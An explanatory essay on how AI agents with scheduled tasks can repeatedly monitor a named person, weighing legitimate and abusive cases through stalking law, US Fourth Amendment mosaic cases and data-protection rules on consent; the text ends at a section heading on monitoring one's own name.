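# When an AI agent may keep monitoring a named person: legitimate and abusive cases

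## How AI agents monitor a named person over time

Recurring monitoring means checking on the same person repeatedly, on a schedule or whenever something about them changes. People have long done this by hand, scanning newspapers for a name or reloading a social media profile. AI agents, which are programs built on language models, can now do it for them by searching the web, opening pages and using the accounts they have access to. With a one-sentence request, a user can get a report every morning on anything new about a named person.

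An instruction of this kind is a standing task, which the user gives once and the agent runs repeatedly until something stops it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same phrase, "standing work", in *Set up routines*. The person who asks for the monitoring is the watcher, and the named person is the target. Standing tasks are useful to parents, carers, reporters and fraud investigators, but also to jealous spouses and stalkers. Whether an agent should accept one depends largely on facts the instruction may leave out, such as how the watcher knows the target, whether the target agreed, and what the watcher will do with the reports.

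### From one instruction to a daily report

A reporter who wants a morning note on a government minister can describe the task in ordinary language, and the product saves that description with a schedule. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes the usual sequence. The agent may ask a few questions, then it proposes a task name, a schedule and instructions, and the user clicks "Schedule". After that, the task runs without further action from the reporter.

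Each run then needs a trigger, and the simplest is a set time. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, the help page for the company's task-running agent, lists two others: an incoming email that fits a filter, and an event within a topic that the agent follows across news, sports or local events. The reporter could ask for a note at seven each morning or whenever the minister makes news.

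Once a run starts, the agent gathers material by searching the web, opening specific pages or reading an account that the user has connected. This is harder for a person than for a flight price because many people can share a name, and the agent has to separate pages about the minister from pages about other people with the same name. A mistake can persist because later runs may build on earlier results.

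The agent next compares each result with the last one, which turns a repeated search into monitoring. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs, notify the user of relevant updates, and stop at a defined end condition. *Automation schedules*, from the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, describes "condition watchers", small scripts that run at each check. The script receives the result saved from the previous check, looks again, and returns true or false along with a new result to save. The language model starts only if the value is true, and it receives a description of the change; otherwise the user sees nothing. If the model's work fails, OpenClaw keeps the old saved result, so the next check can detect the same change again.

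The agent's last step is to summarize what it found and alert the user. ChatGPT sends notifications to a phone or browser, or by email. xAI's Grok assistant also lets users turn notifications off and read the reports when they like. OpenClaw tells users not to limit reports to changes if they asked for a regular digest, so a daily report on a target can arrive even when the target has done nothing new.

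### Products that run standing tasks in late 2026

People have been able to monitor a name online since at least 2003, when Google Alerts launched, according to Android Authority. Google's *Create an alert* still gives "mentions of your name" as an example of what to follow. The user enters a term, chooses how often to be notified, and gets emails when new matching results appear in Google Search. Google News Initiative's *Google Alerts*, a short course for journalists, recommends the tool to reporters covering a beat. The alert only finds the pages, so the user still has to read them, discard those about other people with the same name, and work out what the rest show together.

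Google's "information agents", announced in 2026, take over much of that job. The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) presented them as the next evolution of Google Alerts. They run around the clock, look through blogs, news sites and social posts, and send what Google's *A new era for AI Search* calls a "synthesized update". In one of Google's examples, the agent monitors named people, telling a fan as soon as a favourite athlete announces a sneaker collaboration. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan began to get the agents in June 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). Yutori, a smaller company, had offered always-on agents a year earlier. According to its *Introducing Scouts* (2025), they watch either chosen pages or the whole web, cover dozens of sites in parallel, and keep a record of their steps for the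 user to inspect.

OpenClaw gives the user more control than the main assistants do. In OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, a user grants the agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined piece of work and writes down its scope, its triggers, which actions need approval and when the agent should stop and ask. OpenClaw recommends starting with narrow authority. The company that provides the underlying model may also enforce its own usage rules.

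Web-watching services began by tracking changes to pages and added AI later. Visualping, a Canadian company founded in 2017, takes snapshots of a page on a schedule, highlights what changed, and adds an AI summary and an importance score. Its list of uses for individuals includes "Social-media profile and bio change tracking". The service also keeps every version it has captured, so the watcher can still see a captured line after the target deletes it. According to a 2025 law library post from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, users can select one part of a page to watch, and the free plan covers five pages and 150 checks a month.

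| Maker | Product | Shortest interval between checks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT scheduled tasks | One hour on paid plans, one day on free accounts | Free users (3 active tasks) and paying users (up to 15) |
| Anthropic | Claude Cowork scheduled tasks | One hour | Paying users |
| Google | Gemini Spark schedules | One hour for timed tasks | AI Ultra subscribers (up to 50 active schedules), outside the UK, the European Economic Area and several other places |
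| OpenClaw | Condition watchers | 30 seconds | Anyone who installs the software |
| Visualping | Page monitoring | Five minutes on business plans | Free and paying users |

These figures come from the makers and show what each product permits, which may be more than it does well. Google warns that Spark's run times are approximate and that its monitors do not suit fast-moving data. The makers' examples are mostly about parcels, prices and industry news. But the tools are general, and a user can usually enter a person's name in a task instead of, say, a games console's.

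### Three kinds of source

What a standing task reveals depends on where the agent looks. Public pages are those that anyone can open without logging in, such as news reports, staff lists and open social media profiles. The target may have written these pages or may not know they exist. Although anyone can open them, the target may not have expected one reader to collect them all.

Other pages are open only to an audience the target has chosen, such as friends, followers or members of a group. If the watcher belongs to that audience, an agent can get in through the watcher's login. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists websites that the user is logged into among the things Spark can draw on, and PageCrawl's *Website Change Monitoring* advertises tracking of pages that require a login. An agent that browses this way can open whatever the login opens,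 including friends-only posts, unless the site blocks it. A target who accepted only a friend as a reader can therefore also be monitored by the friend's software. The target can still cut off the agent by removing the watcher from the audience, which isn't possible with public pages.

A watcher may also use someone's credentials to reach accounts and devices, such as the target's email, bank account, cloud storage or phone. The target may have shared the password, the watcher may have set up the account years ago, or the watcher may have taken the password without asking. This category includes stalkerware, which is software sold or used to monitor another person's device secretly. An assistant gains access to an email account when somebody signs in and approves the connection. The sign-in shows that this person had working credentials, but it is weak evidence that the account is theirs.

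Monitoring the watcher's own inbox for emails from the target is different, because the target chose to send them to the watcher. ChatGPT, for example, can start a task when an email arrives from a particular sender.

More private sources can allow deeper intrusion, but the kind of source does not determine whether monitoring is legitimate. A mother may give her daughter a bank login and be glad of the help, while a stalker may need only public pages.

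### What the agent changes

The effort of watching someone used to limit how long anyone kept it up. Visualping quotes a law firm's research director, who recalls that on days when a posting was due, the firm would have a $600-an-hour attorney "sitting and refreshing". A private person had to give up evenings and sleep. Giving an AI agent a standing task removes almost all of this effort, for the worried daughter and the obsessive former partner alike.

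An AI agent can keep monitoring someone when a human watcher would forget, fall asleep, go on holiday or lose interest. Claude Cowork's tasks, for example, run even when the user's computer is asleep. An hourly task makes 8,760 checks in a year from a single instruction, and the watcher may see very few of them. OpenAI tells users that a scheduled task can use up their allowance even when it posts no update, because the model still runs in the background. A count of alerts therefore understates how often the agent has checked, which matters wherever repetition counts against the watcher, as in stalking law. OpenClaw can also let the agent propose the time of its next check, within limits the user sets, so checks can become more frequent without a new request.

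A third change comes from summaries that draw on several sources at once. A running club's results, an employer's staff page and a friend's photographs may each be harmless, but together they can show where someone is on a Sunday morning and who is with them. Combining harmless facts to reveal more than any of them does alone is called aggregation. A patient person could always do it by hand, but an agent does it every time it runs, even if the watcher hasn't thought of the connection.

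Summaries can also protect the target's privacy. A son who asks an agent to report only unusual payments learns less about his father than one who reads every bank statement. How much an agent reveals depends on its instructions as well as its sources.

With a standing task, the watcher no longer has to keep deciding to look, and this is the change that matters most for the ethics. Someone who reloads a profile by hand has to choose to look each time, and may stop out of shame, boredom or second thoughts. A standing task continues until the watcher ends it. A man who sets one up in anger in March will still be getting reports in June, long after he might have stopped looking by himself.

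The products include some safeguards. ChatGPT tasks may pause when they are inactive, and an OpenClaw watcher can switch itself off after its first successful alert. For one type of continuous watcher, OpenClaw can also require the user's approval and warn that the watcher will keep running, and restart after interruptions, until someone disables or deletes it. That warning is useful, but it comes at the start, and none of these safeguards prompts the user to check some weeks later whether the reason for watching still holds.

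Standing tasks can also spread between users. A ChatGPT user can share a task by link, and the recipient can schedule a separate copy, which remains even if the link is later deleted. This is convenient for a shared news digest, but when a group is fixated on one person, the user who set up the original task can no longer stop all the monitoring.

### The cases

Eleven invented watchers show how far the circumstances behind similar tasks can differ.

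- A parent asks for a daily summary of what a 9-year-old does online.
- A parent asks for the same summary about a 16-year-old.
- A daughter wants to know each day that her elderly mother, who makes her own decisions, is well.
- A son keeps an eye on the spending and whereabouts of his father, who has dementia.
- A woman watches for new mentions of her own name, which makes her both watcher and target.
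- A reporter follows a government minister.
- A fan follows a singer's releases, concerts and public appearances.
- An investigator follows a private individual whom a client suspects of fraud.
- A husband watches his wife's messages and movements.
- A man watches his former girlfriend, who no longer answers him.
- A survivor watches the man who abused her, in case he moves closer.

A man monitoring his former girlfriend and a survivor monitoring her abuser could type the same request, asking to be told if a named person moves house or changes jobs. The agent would run the same searches for both. An alert may give the survivor a reason to change her locks, but it may also lead the man to his former girlfriend's home.

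## Why repeated looking differs from looking once

A man who follows his former girlfriend only through public pages can defend himself with a simple argument that has two premises and a conclusion. The reporter and the fan could use the same argument.

1. Anyone may look at a public page.
2. If a person may do each of several acts, that person may do all of them.
3. So anyone may look at a public page every day, for as long as they like.

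The first premise is hard to deny for most pages. A stranger who opens a club's race results or a firm's staff list has done nothing that needs an excuse. A man who plans to find and frighten a woman arguably shouldn't open even one page about her, but the objection is to his plan, and it would apply even if he never looked again.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is false as a general rule. A woman may promise her Saturday evening to either of two friends, but not to both. A neighbour may ring a doorbell once, but not forty times in a night. In both cases, the single act is permissible only if the others are not done as well.

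An argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. People do no wrong by reading the same news site every morning, and a fan who checks a singer's tour page daily learns only what the singer wants fans to know. Anyone who objects to daily monitoring has to show what repeated looks do that a single look doesn't.

### Thirty checks of a running log

Suppose a woman posts her runs to a public exercise log, giving the date, start time and neighbourhood of each. An agent checks the log every morning for thirty days and collects eleven entries.

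| | One entry | Thirty daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| When she runs | One past run, on a Tuesday at 6:40 a.m. | Five Tuesdays out of five at about 6:40, so probably next Tuesday too |
| Days without a run | Nothing | A missing Thursday and Saturday in the third week, so perhaps an illness or a trip |
| Where she starts | One neighbourhood | A new neighbourhood for the last two runs, so perhaps a move |

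Seeing a woman out for a run once shows only where she was that day, but a watcher who sees her run at the same time on five Tuesdays can predict where she will be and wait for her there. *Technology-Facilitated Stalking Behaviors*, a guide from SPARC, a US centre that trains people who help stalking victims, calls surveillance the most commonly identified stalking tactic. Its examples include using technology to monitor a victim's schedule and routine.

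An empty log means little on the first morning, but once the watcher knows the runner's pattern, even a missing Thursday entry suggests that something has happened. The runner cannot prevent this by being careful about each post, because no single post contains the information. The watcher may also be wrong, since a jealous man could act on the belief that she spent the night elsewhere when she only forgot to record a run.

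Much of this aggregation doesn't require repeated checking. If the log keeps its old entries, a visitor who opens it once on the thirtieth day can read all eleven. Nor does repeated checking guarantee aggregation, since someone could glance at the log every morning and remember nothing. Daily checks let the watcher learn of a change while there is still time to act on it, and keep copies of entries that the runner later deletes. A rule based only on the number of looks would miss the visitor who reads a month of entries at once.

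### Effects on the target and the watcher

A woman may shrug if she learns that a former partner once looked up her race results, but if he has looked every morning for three months, she knows that he is intent on her and probably familiar with her habits. 1800RESPECT's *Stalking and monitoring*, a guide from an Australian support service for people facing domestic and family violence, explains that such behaviour scares people into changing their routines and stops them from feeling safe. The guide lists searching online for information about someone as an example.

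This fear comes from the ninety looks together, though each one alone is harmless. It also depends on who is looking. The same woman might be touched to learn that her mother reads the log every day.

Repeated looking may also change the watcher. In *Stalking*, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, defines stalking as "fixed, obsessive, unwanted, and repeated behaviour". SPARC reports that stalkers often change and escalate their behaviour over time, and 1800RESPECT warns that attention that seems friendly at first can become angry or violent.

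These accounts describe people who are already stalking someone, so they don't show that checking a page every day makes an ordinary person fixated. Fixation may instead cause the checking. A standing task could plausibly feed fixation or ease it. It gives a man new material on mornings when he might have forgotten to look, but if it reports only changes, it may send nothing for months and let him think about something else. Growing fixation is therefore a weaker reason than aggregation or the target's fear for treating repeated looking differently.

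### The mosaic cases

A similar argument has come up in American court cases about police tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because the car was in plain view on public roads. If tracking one such journey is not a search, tracking a month of them might not seem to be one either.

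The justices did not accept that conclusion in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* explains, but disagreed about why. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Justice Samuel Alito relied on the long monitoring, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted both grounds. She wrote that GPS monitoring creates a comprehensive record of public movements, with a lot of detail about a person's family, politics, religion and sex life. Lawyers call this mosaic reasoning because individual observations, like tiles, can show little separately but form a picture together.

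In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that reasoning to records of the cell towers that a suspect's phone had connected to. As *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) restates the argument, following a suspect for long had been "difficult and costly", so people could reasonably expect that nobody was cataloguing all their movements, even the public ones, and a new technology should not take that expectation away. The point about cost also applies to AI agents.

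*Carpenter* also shows that the number of looks can matter less than what they reveal. Police ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records at once. The phone records in the case gave the suspect's location an average of 101 times a day.

These cases bind the state, so a private person who reads a running log breaks no constitutional rule, however often he does it. Some of the reasoning also does not apply to him, such as Sotomayor's concern about a government that could track any citizen it chose. The reasoning about information does apply, because four weeks of movements reveal the same things about a woman whether a detective or a former boyfriend has them. The former boyfriend may also have stronger personal reasons to misuse them.

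### The missing threshold

Even if repeated looking can become wrong, nobody could show that the twelfth check of the running log is innocent and the thirteenth is not. The line between innocent and wrongful checking may therefore seem arbitrary, and a watcher can't be sure of staying on the right side of it.

The justices argued over this problem in *Chatrie*. Police had obtained two hours of a bank robbery suspect's phone locations from Google, and the government argued that obtaining records for such a short period was not a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether the threshold would be two hours, six hours, one day or six days. She also asked how often the clock would reset. Under a six-hour limit, could an officer request six hours of data, skip half an hour, and then request the next six?

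The U.S. Supreme Court refused to set a minimum period, partly because of the problem of where to draw the line and partly because even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. Kagan added that keeping a request short offers little protection when officials can pick the hours they want from a record of everything. A watcher whose agent saves a copy of the log every day has a small version of that power, because he can decide months later which mornings to examine.

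Alito, in dissent, accepted that the line may be hard to identify precisely, but thought two hours "surely" too short to reveal the whole of someone's movements. His logic is sound, since a vague line can still have clear cases on each side. Kagan had a more practical concern, that a vague limit would leave defendants and judges guessing.

But her solution does not suit public pages. She stressed that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices and reasonably regard the location records as their own. The runner, by contrast, chose to publish her log, and a rule with no minimum would forbid even a first look at it.

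The more an agent monitors a person, the stronger the justification it needs. Idle curiosity is reason enough for one look at a public page. A month of daily checks needs a better reason, and a year of hourly checks needs a better one still. Monitoring can therefore become unjustified without any single check making it so.

A standing task also makes the problem easier than checking by hand does, because the user describes the whole series at the start instead of building it up one look at a time. If a user asks an agent to check on a named person every morning until further notice, the agent can assess the series before it begins. If it treated each morning's run as a first look, it would reset the clock each day, much like the officer in Kagan's example.

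### How stalking law uses repetition

Legislators have largely avoided the threshold problem by requiring very few acts and relying on other conditions to separate stalkers from everyone else. The UK Parliament passed the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* after several high-profile stalking cases exposed weaknesses in the law, according to *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Oxford University Press, 2016). The Act forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. For a single target, Section 7 requires conduct on at least two occasions, though each act may be lawful by itself.

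Stalking became a separate offence in England and Wales in November 2012, under Section 2A of the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*. The section's examples of conduct associated with stalking include following someone, loitering, "watching or spying on a person", and monitoring a person's use of the internet, email or other electronic communication. The last example could plausibly cover an agent that reports each new post by a target.

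Besides proving that the watcher did these things at least twice, prosecutors must show that the conduct amounted to harassment and that the watcher knew, or ought to have known, that it did. A man who sincerely believes that his former girlfriend welcomes his attention can therefore be guilty if he ought to have known that it was harassment.

US federal law puts more weight on intent. The stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers people who use the internet or another interstate service to engage in a course of conduct. They must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to place someone under surveillance for one of those purposes. The conduct must also put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause, or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. A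 course of conduct means two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose", according to the definition on FindLaw.

The European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024), number 2024/1385, comes closest to describing what an agent does. Despite its title, it protects victims of any gender. Article 6 requires member states to make cyber stalking a crime, and the offence has several conditions:

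- The watcher intentionally places a person under surveillance, repeatedly or continuously.
- The watcher uses information and communication technology to track or monitor the person's movements and activities.
- The watcher has neither the person's consent nor a legal authorisation.
- The conduct is likely to cause the person serious harm.

The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison, and states must also punish those who aid and abet the offence. These are minimum rules, so a state can adopt stricter ones.

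Article 6 makes no exception for public pages and lists no exempt watchers, although the preamble accepts that surveillance can have legitimate reasons. It mentions parents monitoring their children, relatives monitoring the health of ill or elderly people, media monitoring, and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). A reporter who monitors a minister will often have neither consent nor specific legal authorisation, so the reporter's main protection is that Article 6 covers only monitoring likely to cause serious harm.

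Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law. Denmark is not taking part. Others were still working on this in 2026. A bill that reached Luxembourg's parliament in April of that year cites the directive as one of its grounds (Chambre des Députés, 2026).

### One instruction and a hundred checks

Suppose a man gives an agent a single instruction to report anything new about his former girlfriend, and the agent checks a hundred times. He might argue that he acted only once, so there was no course of conduct.

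Under Section 7 in British law, when one person procures another's conduct, it counts as the conduct of both. If a man hires an investigator to follow a woman on ten days, the conduct on all ten days counts as his, even if he signed only one contract. The rule doesn't directly cover AI agents, because the law does not treat them as persons. But it would be strange if replacing the investigator with software improved the man's position. A court could reach the same result by treating the agent as his tool, like a camera on a timer. Section 2A also refers to "acts or omissions", so one could argue that he adds to the conduct each day he fails to switch the task off.

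In an American case, a standing instruction would be good evidence of continuity of purpose. Prosecutors would still need two acts, and could point to separate checks or to the days on which the man opened his reports. The EU offence is the easiest to apply, because "continuously" placing someone under surveillance is enough, however many occasions that involves. None of these provisions mentions AI agents, so how they apply is open to argument until courts decide such cases.

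For ethics, the right count depends on what it is meant to measure. The number of checks is the better measure of the target's exposure, because any check could have captured something about her, whether or not the man read the result. It is a poor measure of his state of mind, because he may have made one decision and then forgotten the task. He is still responsible for every check, because he chose an instruction that was meant to repeat.

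### Monitoring the target never discovers

Many watchers hope the target will never find out, and whether they can still commit an offence depends on the country. Under the 1997 Act, harassment includes causing alarm or distress, which prosecutors would struggle to show if the target didn't know she was being watched. The American statute depends less on her knowledge, because conduct that would reasonably be expected to cause substantial distress can be enough if the watcher had the required intent.

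The offence in the EU directive requires only that serious harm is likely. Under the directive's preamble, the test is whether conduct of that kind usually harms its targets. A prosecutor could therefore argue that secret tracking by a former partner meets the test because it usually ends in harm, even if the target in this case had not yet noticed it. Such cases are rarely discovered without a complaint, and the agent's own records may be the only evidence.

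The moral question remains when no law applies. Suppose the runner never learns of the monitoring and the man never uses what he finds, so her life is unchanged. If people can be wronged only by harm they feel, he has not wronged her.

That conclusion is hard to accept. A man who secretly reads a woman's diary and puts it back has wronged her, even if she never knows. This is partly because he took a risk, since he could not be sure at the start that she would never find out or that he would never act on what he read. The U.S. Supreme Court reasons similarly about police searches, which are "good or bad" from the moment they start, whatever they turn up. But risk cannot be the full explanation, because a perfectly discreet reader would still have done something wrong.

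Another explanation is that a person who is secretly watched decides what to write, where to go and whom to meet in the false belief that nobody is studying her. The watcher knows she is mistaken and relies on it. He interferes with her choices, even though he doesn't restrict her options, because she chooses without knowing a fact she would think important.

The public log complicates this argument, because the runner knows that anyone can read it. But she doesn't know that one man reads every entry and keeps a copy, and she would probably post differently if she did. She shared her times with other runners, so under the theory of contextual integrity, whether his use of them is appropriate depends on the norms of that setting.

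The same reasoning gives different answers for other watchers. A government minister expects reporters to follow his public acts every day, so a reporter who does this without telling him deceives him about very little. A survivor who secretly watches for news that her abuser has moved does hide this from him, but telling him would reveal that she is afraid and paying attention, and he might come looking for her.

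## Consent by the person watched

Secret monitoring wrongs a target partly because she makes her choices without knowing about it. Asking her first would remove that problem, so a watcher may naturally offer her consent as a defence. However, consent is neither sufficient nor necessary for monitoring to be acceptable. Showing this requires a clear account of what counts as consent.

### The conditions of valid consent

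Consent is agreement by the person watched that is informed, free, specific and revocable. ICO's *What is valid consent*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, quotes data protection law's definition of consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and adds that people must be able to withdraw easily at any time. The EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities, treats consent as invalid if it fails any one of the criteria. These rules are written for organisations and generally exempt people acting for purely personal reasons, but they are still a good test of whether someone has really agreed.

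Suppose a woman shares her phone's location with her brother before a long drive and leaves sharing on afterwards. Weeks later, he tells an agent to check her location every hour and send him a summary each evening.

A person who shares her location gives informed consent only if she understands what the recipient will do with it. She may know that he can see her current position on a map, but not that software stores each position, compares it with earlier weeks and works out which places she visits. *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (2025) asked Americans about inferences of this kind. Some participants saw a chart of the types of transport inferred from location data, with a map of the journeys and labels for where each began and ended. Someone who is happy to share her current position may not want to share these inferences.

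Consent is free only if she can refuse without being punished. Incentives are not always a problem, since the ICO accepts that a shop may offer vouchers to customers who agree to marketing. She can still say no if the brother offers to pay for her petrol, but if he owns the flat she rents and hints that he might sell it, she could lose her home by refusing.

Specific consent covers the stated purpose, activities and recipients. The woman who agreed that her brother could follow one drive did not agree to a daily summary of her movements, even though every position in it comes from the feed she switched on. The ICO says there is "no such thing as 'evolving' consent", so a new purpose needs a new agreement. In *Intimate surveillance of the ordinary*, Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues found a related distinction among 147 Belgian teenagers, who generally accepted tracking by people close to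 them if it was not continuous and served only to confirm routine whereabouts. An agent that checks every hour and reports whatever is new would meet neither condition.

### Old consent and withdrawal

UK law sets no time limit on consent, but the ICO warns that it is "likely to degrade over time". In its example, gym members agree to emails about getting in shape for that year's summer holiday, and their consent expires when the summer ends. Under EU guidelines, organisations should refresh consent at appropriate intervals, according to National Law Review's *EDPB issues updated consent guidelines while German Federal Supreme Court follows*.

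People forget that location sharing is on. University of Illinois' *How location sharing apps change the ways we communicate* reports that some respondents in a study of American and British users shared their location with a whole group of friends and then forgot about it. People who can see others' locations may also be unsure why they still have access. InsideHook's *Love in the Time of Location Sharing* is by someone who can see the whereabouts of 30 friends and acquaintances and finds it hard to explain why most of them are still on the list. With a standing task, the brother and sister could both forget the arrangement while the agent continues to run it. An end date would prevent this, and in their case the obvious one was the end of the drive.

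Consent can also be hard to withdraw. If the woman tells her brother to stop and he forgets to cancel the task, the agent will check again an hour later, because it normally takes instructions only from him. For cookies and similar technologies, the ICO's *How do we manage consent in practice* requires that people be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A comparable rule for standing tasks would give the woman her own way to stop the agent, such as a link in a message telling her about the task.

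She can also turn off sharing on her phone, but this may not end the monitoring. An agent with broad instructions could turn to her public running log instead. It might also alert her brother that the feed has stopped, which would draw his attention to her attempt to withdraw. An agent that relies on her consent should treat the end of sharing as a reason to end the task, and should not look for another source of data.

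Under the ICO's guidance, withdrawing consent does not make past use of the data unlawful, but use based on consent must stop as soon as possible. That would rule out searching earlier summaries for new patterns. Copies of the task must also stop, including any that other relatives made from a shared link. The ICO tells researchers not to rely on consent if they could not fully act on a withdrawal, and the same advice suits a watcher who has lost track of the copies.

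### Notice, publication and acquiescence

Watchers often point to something that resembles consent: notice (the target knows about the monitoring), publication (she posted the information publicly), or acquiescence (she put up with the monitoring without objecting). Each can occur without the others.

| What is present | Example |
|---|---|
| Consent | A man giving up gambling asks his sister to check his betting account at some point in the next three months, and not to tell him when she starts. She starts in the second month, and he doesn't know. |
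| Notice | A father tells his 24-year-old daughter that an agent follows the tracker in the car she borrows. She objects, and he carries on. |
| Publication | A runner posts her times for other runners. She has no idea that one man's agent copies every entry. |
| Acquiescence | A woman suspects that her boyfriend has an agent reading her messages. Nobody has told her so, and she says nothing because she wants to avoid an argument. |

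The gambler's case is unusual because people who consent to monitoring normally know when it is happening. He agreed in advance not to be told when he would be checked, because predictable checks would be easier to evade.

Notice without consent is much more common. Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,542 American parents of people aged 18 to 25, and 52% said they tracked their adult child's location. Of the parents who did, 96% said the child knew, but only 54% said they had offered the option not to be tracked. So by their own account, at least two in five of the parents who tracked had a child who knew about it but had not been offered that option, though the children might give a different figure.

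Notice still has some value. The daughter in the borrowed car is no longer deceived, and she can argue with her father or take the bus. But telling someone she is being monitored can also be a way to frighten her.

A watcher can easily mistake silence for consent, because a partner may say nothing out of either contentment or fear. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026), a study of how couples set boundaries around their phones, found that partners often avoided discussing them altogether. The ICO does not accept silence or inactivity as legally valid consent.

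Publication is more like consent, because the runner chose to let strangers read her log. The ICO gives the example of someone who drops a business card into a café's prize draw, and so agrees to the card being used for the draw but not for marketing. Similarly, the runner agreed to let people read her log, but not to a permanent archive of her mornings.

### Whether consent is enough

The claim that consent is sufficient is strongest for mutual location sharing between adults, because each person is both watcher and target and either can switch the sharing off. Location sharing is also common. CivicScience's *How location sharing is shaping connectivity among Americans* found that 41% of US adults shared their location with at least one person, rising to 65% among those aged 18 to 29. All About Cookies' *Location Sharing Survey*, run in August 2025 by a commercial website, put the figure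 at 62% of adults. The gap probably reflects differences in samples and wording. In both surveys people shared most often with a spouse or partner, and All About Cookies found that 42% of those who could see a partner's location checked it every day. Recurring monitoring is therefore already routine for many couples without an agent.

Most people who use location-sharing apps seem content with them. Childs, Gibson and colleagues surveyed 896 American users for *I Had Sort of a Sense that I Was Always Being Watched* (2024). Sharing made 64% feel safer, while 7% had had an uncomfortable experience. In a pilot with 100 people, 27% reported an uncomfortable experience, but the researchers suspected that a series of yes-or-no questions about bad experiences had pushed the figure up, and they rewrote the survey. The true rate is therefore uncertain.

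How free people feel to stop sharing their location depends on who is watching. In interviews by Childs and colleagues, the mildest problem, "overstepped boundaries", usually involved acquaintances, and nearly everyone affected solved it by switching off access. Parents and partners were harder to refuse. One man in his thirties, whose mother had questioned him about his movements for years, faked his location and later pretended that the app would not install on his new phone. In the most serious cases, some people faced threats when they stopped sharing. One participant resumed sharing after their boyfriend threatened to call the police or report them missing. The researchers chose the 23 interviewees because they had reported concerns or bad experiences, so the interviews show that stopping can be hard, but not how often.

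Other studies suggest that the pressure extends beyond a few unhappy couples. Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto (2025) held focus groups with 28 Australians aged 16 to 25 and reported that young people found it hard to opt out because partners took it as a sign of distrust. *Youth support for tracking apps raises red flag for coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that 18.6% of people aged 18 to 24 thought it reasonable to expect to track a partner whenever they wanted, compared with 13.6% of all adults. In a survey by Life360, which sells location sharing, 21% said that a partner's refusal to share might be a dealbreaker, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Is a relationship 'official' if you're not sharing locations*. In an All About Cookies survey, 17% of respondents regretted sharing their location with a spouse or partner. None of these figures directly measures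 how many people want to stop sharing but feel unable to.

It is hard to define when consent is free. The European Data Protection Board regards consent as invalid if refusing it brings negative consequences. Applied strictly to couples, that standard would invalidate almost any agreement between two people who mind disappointing each other. A more workable test is whether the person watched could refuse and still keep what the watcher has no right to take away, such as her safety, her home or contact with her children. A boyfriend may end the relationship if she refuses, but he may not threaten her. Under coercive control, in which one person dominates another through monitoring, isolation and rules, even cheerful agreement may not be free.

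Location sharing that is still switched on is weak evidence of valid consent. It also does not show that both people agreed to the same thing. With identical phone settings, one person may only glance at the map before cooking dinner while the other has an agent write up every journey.

Suppose a woman gives fully valid consent to monitoring by her partner's agent. She understands exactly what the agent will do, wants it done, and can end it whenever she likes. She then has no complaint about monitoring that stays within those terms. Outsiders may find the arrangement stifling, but adults are entitled to live in ways that others would dislike.

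A person who consents to being monitored cannot consent for other people. If she gives the agent access to her inbox, it can read what her friends wrote to her in confidence. If it tracks her location when she visits a friend who is hiding from a violent husband, it may record where the friend is staying. Valid consent therefore usually settles whether the monitoring wrongs her, but not whether it wrongs someone else.

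### Whether consent is necessary

If monitoring always required consent, a reporter would need a minister's permission to follow the minister's decisions, and would probably lose it after publishing a critical article. A charity's donors could not monitor a director they suspected of misusing funds unless the director agreed. Ministers and directors who were hiding misconduct would have the most reason to refuse.

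Requiring consent would make a survivor's safety checks impossible in practice. She would have to tell the man who abused her about them, which would be dangerous. Even if he agreed, he could withdraw his consent on the day he moved.

Taking office is not consent in the sense defined above, and neither is committing abuse, so the rule can't be rescued by saying that these targets consented. The minister may have expected scrutiny, but never agreed to a particular watcher or task, and cannot revoke the supposed agreement without resigning. The abuser did not agree to anything. The public's interest in how ministers use their power justifies monitoring the minister, and the survivor's need to stay safe justifies monitoring the abuser. Calling these reasons consent hides both the reasons and their limits. For example, the survivor's safety justifies telling her that the man has moved to her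 town, but not sending her daily reports on his new girlfriend.

Data protection law doesn't always require consent. The UK Information Commissioner's Office describes consent as one of several lawful bases for using personal data. It sometimes recommends "legitimate interests" instead, a basis that requires an organisation to weigh its purpose against the effect on the person.

Consent matters most when the monitoring is supposed to benefit the person watched. A daughter who wants a daily report that her mother is well is acting for her mother's sake, so if her mother understands the offer and declines it, the daughter loses her main reason to go ahead. A reporter or survivor who monitors someone is protecting other people, or themselves, from something that person might do, and letting that person refuse would defeat the purpose. This distinction is harder to apply to children, and to adults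 who have lost the capacity to decide, because someone else may have to judge what is good for them.

A watcher who goes ahead without consent needs to show that the target threatens something the watcher or the public is entitled to protect, and that asking for consent would defeat the purpose. A jealous man can't justify watching his girlfriend without her consent by saying that he is protecting himself from being deceived. She is free to see whom she likes, and he can protect himself by asking her whether she is seeing someone else, or by leaving.

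### Monitoring one's own name

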